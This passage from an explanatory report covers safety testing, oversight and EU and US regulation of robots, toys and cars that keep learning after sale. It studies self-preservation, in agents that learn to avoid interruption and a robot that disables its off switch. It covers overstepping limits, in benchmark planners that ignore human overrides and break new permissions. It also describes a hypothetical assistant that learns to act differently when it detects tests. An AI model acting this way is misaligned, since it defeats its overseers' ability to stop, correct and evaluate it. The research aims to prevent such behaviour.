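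Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot treat an unanswered question as a possible danger. For example, a robot that can't see where a lamp's cord runs should look from another side or ask. They also propose storing safety rules separately from tasks, so that a guest's request can't cancel a homeowner's rule. Robots would keep a restriction until there is evidence that the danger has passed. The paper doesn't test these proposals.

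Filters therefore help the three kinds of product to different degrees. Most of the harm a car or a repair arm can do comes from speed and force, which a filter can measure. Almost all the danger from a talking toy comes from what it says, so its maker has to rely on learned checks of meaning and on removing abilities the toy doesn't need. Removing abilities also works for robots. If a family keeps its medicines in a cabinet the robot can't open, the robot can't hand them to a child, whatever it has learned.

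## Can people predict, correct and stop a machine that keeps changing?

A safety filter can't determine whether a bottle of pills belongs on a low table, so a person still has to notice such mistakes and step in. Stopping the machine is easier than predicting or correcting it, as long as the stop switch doesn't depend on anything the machine has learned. Predicting what the machine will do after months of learning is harder, and so is correcting it without teaching it to avoid correction.

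### Predicting the next movement

A technician who has watched a robot arm pause before each of its last 500 swings may reach past it during the pause. If the arm then learns to finish sooner by not pausing, it could hit the technician, while a newcomer who had not learned to rely on the pause would have kept clear.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion predictable if it matches what people expect from a robot whose goal they know, and legible if people who don't know the goal can work it out early.

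Their models assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. In a simplified version, someone watches an arm reach for one of two cups and gives each cup a probability proportional to

exp(−k · d)

where d is the distance from the hand to that cup and k is how strongly the person expects efficiency. Suppose the cups stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 15 cm to the left and the other 15 cm to the right, and k is 0.1 per cm. The arm is reaching for the left cup:

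| Path | Total length | Probability of the left cup when the hand is 20 cm forward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cup | 42.7 cm | 71% |
| Out to the left, then forward | 45 cm | 83% |

The straight path is more predictable, but the bent one is more legible. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the prediction that these two properties can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), novices understood the robot better when it exaggerated its motion within a set limit, but exaggeration beyond that limit confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

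Learning can work against both properties. HIL-SERL, for example, rewards a robot for finishing sooner, which favours short paths and short pauses whether or not people can follow them. Sinha and colleagues note that most large robot models are optimised for task performance rather than for how people perceive the motion, and that whether such models can produce legible motion is still an open question. Safety systems can also interfere. According to *But where are you going*, an emergency stop on an industrial mobile robot typically overrides any considerate motion the engineers had planned.

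People can get used to a robot's movements, and Dragan (2015) treats this familiarisation as part of making motion predictable. But familiarisation helps only while the robot keeps moving the same way. If a technician needs five shifts to get used to a change and the robot changes after every shift, the technician never gets used to it. If the robot changes once every 20 shifts, the technician can predict its movements for 15 of them. A maker can therefore make a learning machine easier to work with by holding changes back and introducing them together at announced times.

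### When interruptions teach the wrong lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. If a trip takes as long as sorting, going outside earns 0.5 points on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor job more important.

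If a family often stops a home robot in the kitchen, the robot could learn to clean the kitchen when nobody is there to stop it, even if it has no concept of an off switch.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules update the estimated value of an action towards slightly different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning values an action using the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes there. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a trip ends after one box. Stepping outside earns nothing, but once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Even if someone forces the robot to stop, Q-learning still values stepping outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which beats 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa includes the forced stops, so if half the trips end that way, it values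 stepping outside at 0.45 on average. That is less than 0.6, so the robot stays indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. The interruption also has to act on the robot's choice of action, as if the robot had decided to stop. If it looks like an event in the surroundings, such as a person carrying the robot away, the robot can still learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that deleting interrupted episodes from the data is likely to bias the learning.

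The proof requires that pressing the button sometimes has no effect, so that the robot can keep exploring, although this must happen less and less often. No plant would accept an emergency stop like that. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which include PPO, can easily be made safely interruptible.

A robot that leaves interruptions out of its learning rightly learns nothing when someone stops it because of rain, but it also learns nothing when someone stops it from dropping a pan on a person's foot. Sirius and the arm that learns from pushes both learn from human intervention. A product could therefore have one control for "stop" and another for "stop, that was wrong", and learn only from the second. In an emergency people will press whichever is closer, so the machine should ask later why they pressed it.

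### The off-switch game

A machine that plans ahead could have a reason to prevent a person from stopping it, because it can't finish its task while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when such a machine would leave its switch alone. The robot in the game tries to maximise the benefit U to a person, but is uncertain what U is. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's gain from waiting is

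Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

Suppose a plant robot is about to restart a pump. The restart is worth 10 points if the operator wants it and −10 if not, and the robot assigns probability p to the operator wanting it. One operator always decides correctly, and another is wrong 5% of the time.

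| p | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, perfect operator | Value of waiting, 5% error | Gain from waiting, 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | +3.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | −0.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

With the perfect operator, the gain from waiting shrinks from 4 points to zero as the robot becomes certain. With an operator who makes mistakes with probability e, the gain is 10 × (1 − p − e), so the robot waits only while it is more likely to be wrong than the operator. With a larger penalty for an unwanted restart, the robot keeps waiting at higher levels of certainty, but it still stops waiting once it is certain enough. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the robot waits when it is 99.9% certain but not when it is 99.99% certain.

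Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result: if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. They also describe a case where a machine shouldn't defer. If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

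Learning in use tends to make a machine more certain, sometimes wrongly. In the earlier example, five misread pushes convinced the cup-carrying robot of the wrong aim with over 99.99% probability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must have some uncertainty. But if designers add too much, the robot will defer so much that it is no longer useful, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

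### Objections to the game

The robot may misunderstand the person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that can book a hotel at once or ask first. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. On these figures, asking is better only if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, less than about 1.2% of the time. If the value ranges from −40 to 60 instead, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, so asking remains better up to an error rate of about 31%. A confident machine in a noisy plant could easily exceed the 1.2% threshold.

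Neth also doubts that every machine would value the answer. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected benefit and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, and some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can lead a machine to avoid information. Designers could avoid such rules, but many people are cautious in this way and may want machines that decide as they do.

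Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, in which the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it had other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, gathering information and then deciding for itself. *The shutdown problem* (2024) reaches a broader negative result. Its three theorems suggest that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

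The game gives a reason not to build a stop that depends on the machine's agreement, because that agreement can disappear as the machine becomes more confident. The stop should be separate hardware, as in lockout, though the machine can still use its uncertainty to decide when to ask a question. This doesn't mean that today's toys or robot arms will disable their switches. Neth points out that nothing in current model designs obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game.

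### Who can oversee the machine

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, warns that human intervention gives limited protection when people lack the information, time or authority to act. Each kind of overseer lacks something different:

| Overseer | What they can see | How fast they can act | What they can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | What the toy says and does | At once | Whether a reply is unsafe or the toy is steering them |
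| Parent | Some of the play, and transcripts if the app has them | Minutes to days | Conversations they missed, or slow changes in the child |
| Driver | The road and the car's movements | Seconds, if paying attention | How the latest update changed the car |
| Technician | The machine up close and its repair history | Seconds to stop it, minutes to lock it off | Why a learned model changed its output |
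| Plant operator | Alarms and trends from many machines | Seconds, with a remote stop | Conditions beside the machine, such as a worker behind a panel |
| Maker | Test results and records from the whole fleet | Hours to weeks | What is normal in one home or plant |

The people who can act fastest often understand the learned system least. Drivers also watch less closely as a car improves, and many parents have only weak controls over a toy.

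It therefore makes sense to give different people different powers. Anyone nearby, including a child, should be able to stop a toy or a robot arm. Fewer people should be able to restart it, and fewer still to teach it or change what it has learned.

A stop button also has to suit the machine, since an abrupt halt can be dangerous. In the toddler's car, pressing the button could make the car pull over at the next safe place and call a parent. The child could then report a problem without being able to stop the car in the middle of a motorway.

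### Separate controls for moving and learning

A single off button mixes up several things a person may want to do:

| Control | What it does | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brings the machine to a safe halt | The lesson that caused the movement |
| Pause learning | Lets the machine work without changing further | Bad habits it already has |
| Rollback | Restores earlier parameters and memory | Damage already done, or the source of the bad lesson |
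| Factory reset | Deletes what the machine has learned from its users | Records already uploaded and models trained on them |

A family might pause learning while guests are staying, and a technician might do so while looking for a fault, because a machine that changes between tests is hard to diagnose. The pause has to stop changes to stored memory as well as to parameters. The machine should also exclude anything it records during the pause from later training, or it will learn the same things afterwards.

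The owner should be able to roll back what an individual machine has learned, while the maker has to roll back a model shared by a fleet. Their interests can conflict if an owner prefers an old version with a known dangerous fault. The maker could let owners choose only among versions it still considers safe, but it would then have to explain why it withdrew the others.

A useful notice of change describes behaviour, for example "the arm no longer pauses before it swings". The maker can write this notice for a shared update, but may not know what has changed when a machine learns by itself. In that case, the software could run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and list the largest differences for the owner to approve. This comparison would miss changes in situations that weren't recorded.

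A log should record which version was running, what the sensors detected, what the machine did, whether a safety filter intervened, who corrected the machine and what it learned from the correction. A fixed component should write the log, because the machine's own account may be wrong. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot can produce a plan that sounds sensible and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Detailed logs are also a privacy risk, as the exposed toy conversations showed.

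### A first test of overrides and upgrades

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether robot planners finish their tasks and whether they remain controllable. It ran four planners through 125 scenarios in simulated homes. In 25 of these, a person stepped in during the task to stop the robot or change its instructions. In another 25, an upgrade changed the robot's capabilities or permissions partway through.

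| Planner | Obeyed the person | Detected the upgrade | Broke the new permissions | Finished the task, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues only task success | 0% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Picks actions that seem feasible | 0% | 68% | 28% | 90% |
| Writes its own control code | 40% | 40% | 47% | 88% |
| Has added checks and logging | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

In the scenarios with human intervention, the planner with added checks finished 52% of its tasks, while the two planners that never obeyed finished all of theirs. A robot that stops when told will leave some work undone, so a buyer who compared only completion rates would choose the robots that ignore people.

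The test is small, and it favours the planner with added checks because those checks closely match what the benchmark measures and the two planners that scored 0% could not detect an override. The planner that picks feasible actions and the one that writes its own code were also simplified imitations of published systems. Even the planner with added checks scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plans after an upgrade.

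All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery from faults, which Qin and colleagues attribute to scenarios that were too easy. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring recovery directly by introducing faults and recording how often the machine's fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes.

### Resale, shared use and responsibility

A used machine may come with habits its new owner never taught it. A home robot that learned to reach over a low gate in a house without children might be sold to a family with a toddler. Its memory may also reveal when the previous owners were usually out. Resetting machines before resale should therefore be standard.

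A complete reset could create a different danger, because the machine would also lose what it had learned about its own body. For example, a car reset at sale would lose what it had learned about its worn brakes, though the brakes would still be worn. Makers should store lessons about people and places separately from measurements of wear, so that a reset deletes only the lessons. Explicit safety rules, such as staying out of a certain room, also need to be stored separately, and the new owner should review them.

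The person using a rented or shared machine often isn't the one who taught it. A hire car could keep each driver's preferences in a separate profile and delete it when the rental ends. When a plant leases robots, the contract should state who may pause learning, who approves lessons and who keeps the logs. Otherwise, the plant and the supplier may each assume that the other is checking the changes.

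Suppose a technician keeps pushing a robot arm to hurry it along, and the arm learns to skip its pause and hits a colleague. The technician taught the arm to skip the pause, the plant left learning switched on, and the maker let the arm unlearn a pause that protected people. It seems reasonable to give most of the responsibility to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. Here that is the maker, which could have put the pause outside the learned policy. If the technician had bypassed a lock protecting the pause, the technician would bear more of the responsibility, and so would the plant if it had tolerated this.

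Owners can't inspect a machine's parameters, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for every habit it picks up from ordinary use. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive supports this view by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers choose what the machine can learn, from whom, and whether it keeps a record that would let an investigator trace a lesson, even if they can't foresee every lesson an owner will teach.

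## How can a product that will change be tested and approved?

A test result applies only to the version tested. If a robot passes in January and keeps learning until June, the result may no longer hold. Testers can monitor the machine over time, and regulators can approve a defined range of changes before the maker sells the machine. EU law on machinery and US rules on medical devices already allow for changes planned in advance. Planning changes in advance protects people only if the maker can specify what may change and detect when a change exceeds the approved range.

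### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malicious software. After release, it learns from users' reactions. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when someone objects. The test results on its refusals are then out of date, even though nobody attacked it and no developer released a new version.

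Testing more often helps, but the assistant can also learn from the tests. It might then learn to be careful whenever a question looks like a test. Testers can switch off learning during a test, though the assistant may already have learned from earlier tests how to tell them from ordinary questions.

A product that learns by storing memories can't always be fixed by deleting a bad one. Memories of ordinary jobs made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less cautious, and there was no single harmful entry to delete. The Oxford group limits its argument to systems whose parameters change, because a bad memory can be deleted, but this distinction is too sharp for products.

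The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state, logs of what it has learned, a separation between the parts that learn and the parts that keep it safe, and certification that continues after release. It considers none of these fully developed. It also suggests checking, after every update, the mechanism behind a safe behaviour, such as the parts of a network that produce refusals. Such checks could reveal damage before the behaviour changes, but researchers have no mature methods for tracking these mechanisms while a network learns.

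### Testing the path a machine takes

Ideally, testers would examine a machine after every change. If a maker sold 10,000 toys, each toy saved something new every day, and a full test took an hour, the maker would need more than 400 test stations running day and night.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers study the paths a system can take as it learns. Before release, they would map how ordinary use and deliberate misuse could change it. After release, they would forecast how each individual system will change.

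Testers do the mapping in a sandbox, where they run many copies of the system through long series of simulated interactions. At regular intervals, they suspend learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. They use these records to train a monitor, a second program that predicts a system's later behaviour from its present state and likely next experiences. For a maintenance robot, testers might run 100 simulated copies through a year of work with careful, hurried and careless technicians. If three copies learned to skip a safety pause, the monitor could look for whatever those three had in common a month earlier.

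Like weather forecasts, forecasts of this kind can fail if tiny differences grow. If two robots start out 0.001 apart on some measure of behaviour and the gap doubles every week, it will be about 1 after ten weeks. Measuring the starting point twice as precisely would extend the forecast by only one week.

A learning system can also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox may reveal only some of them. A robot that learns from patient technicians might settle into working slowly. With one impatient technician, it might instead settle into working fast and continue after that person leaves, because everyone now expects it. Testers can prove that a bad pattern exists by finding one example, but to rule one out they need a guarantee about every state the robot could reach.

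Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing systems that are easier to forecast. With some learning rules, differences between copies of a robot shrink. If the gap between two copies halved every week, it would be about a thousandth of its original size after ten weeks. A maker can also pause learning before the robot changes more than anyone can predict, or return the robot to an earlier version when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable.

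Their paper argues for a research programme but doesn't test it on robots. It is mainly about general-purpose systems and accepts that a system learning well-defined tasks can be fully tested after each learning step. A maintenance robot with a dozen fixed jobs may therefore be much easier to approve than a toy that can talk about anything.

### Four measures for a machine that changes

Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for humanoid robots that keep learning. These measures would also work for simpler machines. Let u be the useful work a robot does between two updates. Then something in the robot's surroundings changes, such as the design of a valve.

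- **Adaptation rate** is 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of updates until u is back to at least (1 − ε) times its old level. The tester chooses the small tolerance ε.
- **Transient cost** is the work lost in the meantime, the sum of (old u − present u) from the change until recovery.
- **Forgetting rate** is the average, over all skills the robot had mastered, of its best past score minus its present score.
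- **Safety-regression rate** is the share of updates after which the robot was outside its permitted limits.

Suppose a robot completes 40 jobs a week and updates once a week. The plant then installs new valves, and the robot completes 20, 28, 34 and 38 jobs over the next four weeks. With ε at 5%, it has recovered in the fourth week, when it is within 5% of its old rate. Its best scores on three older skills were 98%, 95% and 99%, and its present scores are 97%, 95% and 90%. It broke its limits once in 20 updates.

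| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1/3 | 0.33 per week |
| Transient cost | 20 + 12 + 6 + 2 | 40 jobs, or one week's work |
| Forgetting rate | (1 + 0 + 9)/3 | 3.3 percentage points |
| Safety-regression rate | 1/20 | 5% |

The average loss is only 3.3 points, but the robot now fails at the third skill ten times as often as before, which could be dangerous if that skill is releasing a trapped sleeve. Buyers should therefore see the worst loss as well as the average, and separate scores for safety skills. The safety-regression rate also doesn't reflect severity, since it counts slightly exceeding a speed limit and crushing a hand as one violation each.

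A robot that partly chooses its own tasks can score well by avoiding those it would fail. Slow recovery may come from a poor learning method or an unusually hard change, so robots must face the same changes to be compared fairly. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests humanoids this way, although they consider most of the parts for one available. They also found that robot safety standards assume fixed behaviour and give no clear way to recertify a robot whose behaviour changes.

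### What EU machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most industrial robots. Cars have their own approval law, and many household appliances fall under other rules, so whether the regulation covers a home robot depends on how the law classifies it.

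Makers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Another is machines with such a system built in, though only that system needs the outside assessment.

The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. A camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes close performs a safety function, while a model that decides which bolt to loosen first usually doesn't. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to avoid using learning in the parts that protect people. Engineers also do this when they put a fixed safety filter around a learned policy.

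The outside assessor is a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated. The maker can choose among three procedures:

| Procedure | What the notified body examines | How it suits a machine that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination | A design, which the maker must then match in every unit | Well, if the assessed part stays fixed |
| Full quality assurance | The maker's own system for design, production and testing | Better for frequent updates, because it covers how the maker produces and checks them |
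| Unit verification | One individual machine | Poorly, because the result describes one machine on one day |

The last column is an inference from how the procedures work, since the regulation doesn't recommend one for learning machines.

The maker must also assess the risks of software updates it foresees and of any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. Annex III of the regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year, and a log of safety software versions must remain available for five years.

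Authorities can request the source code if they need it to check a machine. But the regulation defines source code as the installed software in a form that humans can understand, and a file with five billion parameters doesn't fit that definition. An inspector could therefore receive the complete source code and still learn little about why the robot moved.

### Does a frozen model have "self-evolving behaviour"?

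None of the regulation's 38 definitions covers "self-evolving behaviour". This matters most for a model that performs a safety function but has its parameters fixed before sale, such as a camera system trained to recognise people. If the phrase covers such a system, the maker needs a notified body; otherwise, the maker may be able to assess it alone.

Cristal Standards (2025) takes the broad view in its advice to industry, arguing that a model's evolution happens during training and appears in operation, so it makes no difference whether learning continues after sale. On this view, most machine-learning components with safety functions need outside assessment. The regulation's preamble partly supports this reading. The European Union justifies outside assessment partly by the systems' dependence on data and their opacity, and frozen networks have both properties. The preamble exempts software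 that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A trained network can't learn once it is frozen, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

The narrow view starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen model responds to the same input in the same way until someone replaces it, so its behaviour doesn't evolve, let alone by itself. The preamble also refers to machines that learn new actions and to risks that arise during a product's life as its behaviour evolves. In 2021 the European Commission proposed outside assessment for all AI systems that perform safety functions, but the final law uses the narrower phrase, which suggests that legislators meant to leave some AI out.

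The narrow view seems to fit the text better, but there is a good safety argument for the broad view, because a frozen detector can miss a person in unusual clothing just as unpredictably as one that still learns. No court has ruled on the question, and the regulation doesn't apply yet. Commission guidance could help sooner, but it wouldn't bind the courts. A cautious maker would use a notified body for any learned safety function rather than risk having to withdraw the product later.

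A frozen model with stored memory raises a separate difficulty, because its behaviour can still change. If a safety system saved the places where people usually stand and watched other places less closely, its behaviour would evolve in the ordinary sense of the word, so it should count as self-evolving even on the narrow view.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems. It originally applied these duties directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply. The main duties will now come through machinery law.

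The Commission has to write those duties. It must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

- the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy
- the maker's quality management and its keeping of logs
- monitoring after sale
- reports of serious incidents

The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own high-risk duties start for products such as toys and lifts. Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object to the Commission's text, and can extend that period by two more. Until the EU has standards for AI in machinery, makers can follow the AI Act's standards instead. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, but that the regulation's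 basic safety requirements still apply in full.

The change should reduce duplicated work. Without it, a robot maker would have to follow two laws that both require a risk assessment, technical documents and monitoring, but don't always use matching terms. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and for them a second set of paperwork may cost more than the added safety is worth. People who write machinery rules also know more about guards, brakes and emergency stops than people who write general AI laws. The Omnibus requires the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

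The main objection is that the replacement doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check whether the protection will be consistent. If each industry gets its own version of the AI rules, the versions may diverge, and a company that sells the same vision model for toys and for robots would have to follow both. The list of duties to carry over also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires businesses that use a high-risk system to monitor it and inform the maker of risks. When a robot learns inside a customer's plant, the customer often notices bad behavior first. Worker safety law gives employers duties too, but it doesn't necessarily require them to tell the maker what a robot has learned.

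The dispute about frozen models also affects these rules. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside assessment of the product. If "self-evolving" excludes the frozen camera system, that system might not have to be assessed by a notified body or meet the Commission's new AI requirements.

The Omnibus introduces codes that show which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess under the AI Act, including a separate code for systems that learn from their environment. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's duties start may keep selling the same model without meeting those duties, as long as the design stays unchanged. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether something a machine learns by itself is a change in its design.

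### Approving changes before they happen

If every change needed a new approval, a learning machine would be impractical. Regulators can instead approve the changes together with the product.

Medical devices are the clearest example. In 2022 the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept predetermined change control plans, and the agency published its final guidance for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software and test each change, and assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. The plan can cover updates that a device makes automatically and updates that differ from one hospital to another.

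Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set. The plan couldn't allow the program to start diagnosing tumours, because the program's intended use has to stay the same.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. But a change doesn't count as substantial if the maker had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documents.

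The Omnibus doesn't list Article 43 among the provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery, but the Machinery Regulation has a similar rule. Under that rule, a modification is substantial only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A company that makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

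| | US medical devices | EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes need no new approval | Those in an authorised plan | Those the maker set in advance and documented | Those the maker foresaw or planned |
| Who checks the plan | The FDA | A notified body, or the maker where the law allows | A notified body for self-evolving safety functions, otherwise usually the maker |
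| When it applies | Already in use | High-risk duties for products start in August 2028 | From 20 January 2027 |

The machinery rule is the loosest of the three. A maker could claim to have foreseen almost anything by writing that "the robot will adapt to its workplace". The maker would then have to assess the risks of everything that sentence covers, which is impossible to do properly. A vague plan should therefore fail the risk assessment, but if no outside body is involved, only the maker and perhaps a later investigator would find out.

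The rule is also written for modifications made by a person or company. If a robot learns something its maker never foresaw, the technician working beside it hasn't clearly modified anything. The maker would still have to correct or recall the robot if it no longer met the safety requirements.

### A change plan for a maintenance robot

A plan for a robot that inspects pumps and tightens fittings might look like this. All the values are invented.

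| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| May change | Order of inspections, time allowed for each job, grip force between 10 and 40 newtons |
| May not change | Top speed, protective distance, lockout steps, the release of a trapped person |
| Test before each update | No failures in 299 trials of each protected skill |
| Comparison | With the version the notified body assessed |
| Learning stops if | The robot breaks a protected limit, or more than 5% of its jobs differ from the tested conditions |
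| After a failed test | The robot keeps its present version, and the maker informs the plant |

Suppose the robot learns that icy handles need a grip of 35 newtons. That is within the plan, so the robot can adopt the change once the change has passed the tests. If the handles need 45 newtons, the maker has to apply for a wider range and show that the stronger grip is safe.

The number 299 comes from the level of confidence the plant wants. If the true success rate were 99%, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect result is therefore good evidence that the robot succeeds more than 99% of the time. At two minutes per trial, each skill takes about ten hours to test. Testing five protected skills takes about 50 hours, so the robot could update every month but not every night. The maker could run most trials in a simulator, but would then need to show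 that the simulator still matches a robot whose joints have worn.

Medical software is easier to retest than a robot. A computer can run a new version on thousands of stored scans in an afternoon, and an error in the test harms nobody. A robot has to repeat physical movements, and the worst situations are too dangerous to stage with real people.

### How vehicle rules handle updates

Cars have had rules for software changes longer than most products. UN Regulation No. 156 has been in force since 2021 and has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. It requires a carmaker to hold a certificate for how it manages updates, and to renew that certificate at least every three years. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must check whether it affects anything covered by the car's approval, such as braking or steering. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval first.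 Identification numbers link the software to the approval, so an inspector can check whether a car has the right version. The carmaker must also tell owners about the update, and if an installation fails, the car must return to its previous version or a safe state.

Other UN rules cover the driving itself. Regulation No. 157 has allowed automated lane keeping since 2021, and Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. Countries have been preparing a general UN regulation for automated driving systems, and the draft went to the UN's vehicle forum in 2026. The draft relies on audits of the maker, reports from cars in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

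These rules work well for fleet learning, because the maker tests a shared model and releases it as a numbered version, but they work badly for a car that changes its own driving parameters. Such a car would have no new version number after learning from a winter on snowy roads, and an authority would have no chance to step in before the car drove with what it had learned. A car that only saves its owner's preferred following distance is simpler to approve, because the authority can assess the whole range of distances the owner can choose from once.

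The United States has no such approval before sale. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator investigates afterwards. In the Waymo school bus case, the company released a fix and announced a recall, and a year later the regulator was still asking whether the fix had been adequate.

### Where a plan fails

A list of permitted ranges can be safe item by item and unsafe in combination. Suppose a plan lets a robot learn to move at up to 1.5 m/s and to carry up to 20 kilograms. Its arm weighs 20 kilograms and its brakes exert 200 newtons, so the stopping distance is

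d = m · v² / (2 × 200)

where m is the mass of the arm and its load, and v is the speed. The plan allows 15 centimetres.

| Speed | Load | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | None | 11 cm |
| 1 m/s | 20 kg | 10 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 20 kg | 23 cm |

The robot would pass a test at top speed without a load and another at its usual speed with a full load. It could then learn to carry a full load at top speed and need 8 centimetres more to stop than the plan allows. With ten adjustable settings and five values for each, there are almost 10 million combinations, and testing each for one minute would take over 18 years. The plan should therefore limit the stopping distance directly, with a fixed component that enforces it, and let the robot choose any combination within that limit.

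This works when the maker can measure what matters. A plan that lets a talking toy "learn the child's interests" sets no useful limit, because an interest can lead to any topic. A toy that may only learn which of 500 approved stories a child prefers is a different matter, since someone can read all 500. (The temporary bans in California and New York postpone this problem for many talking toys.)

The other weak point is detecting harmful changes. Suppose a robot does 20 jobs a day, and something it learns raises its rate of dangerous errors from 1 in 10,000 jobs to 1 in 1,000. The first error at the new rate would take 50 days on average, and a single error wouldn't show that the rate had changed. If 100 robots shared the same updated model, the first error would appear after about half a day on average, and the maker would soon see enough errors to detect the increase. If each robot had learned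 separately, their errors might have nothing in common, and pooling the records could hide one bad robot among 99 good ones. A maker that lets machines learn individually therefore has to test each machine's protected skills regularly, because accidents would take too long to reveal a problem.
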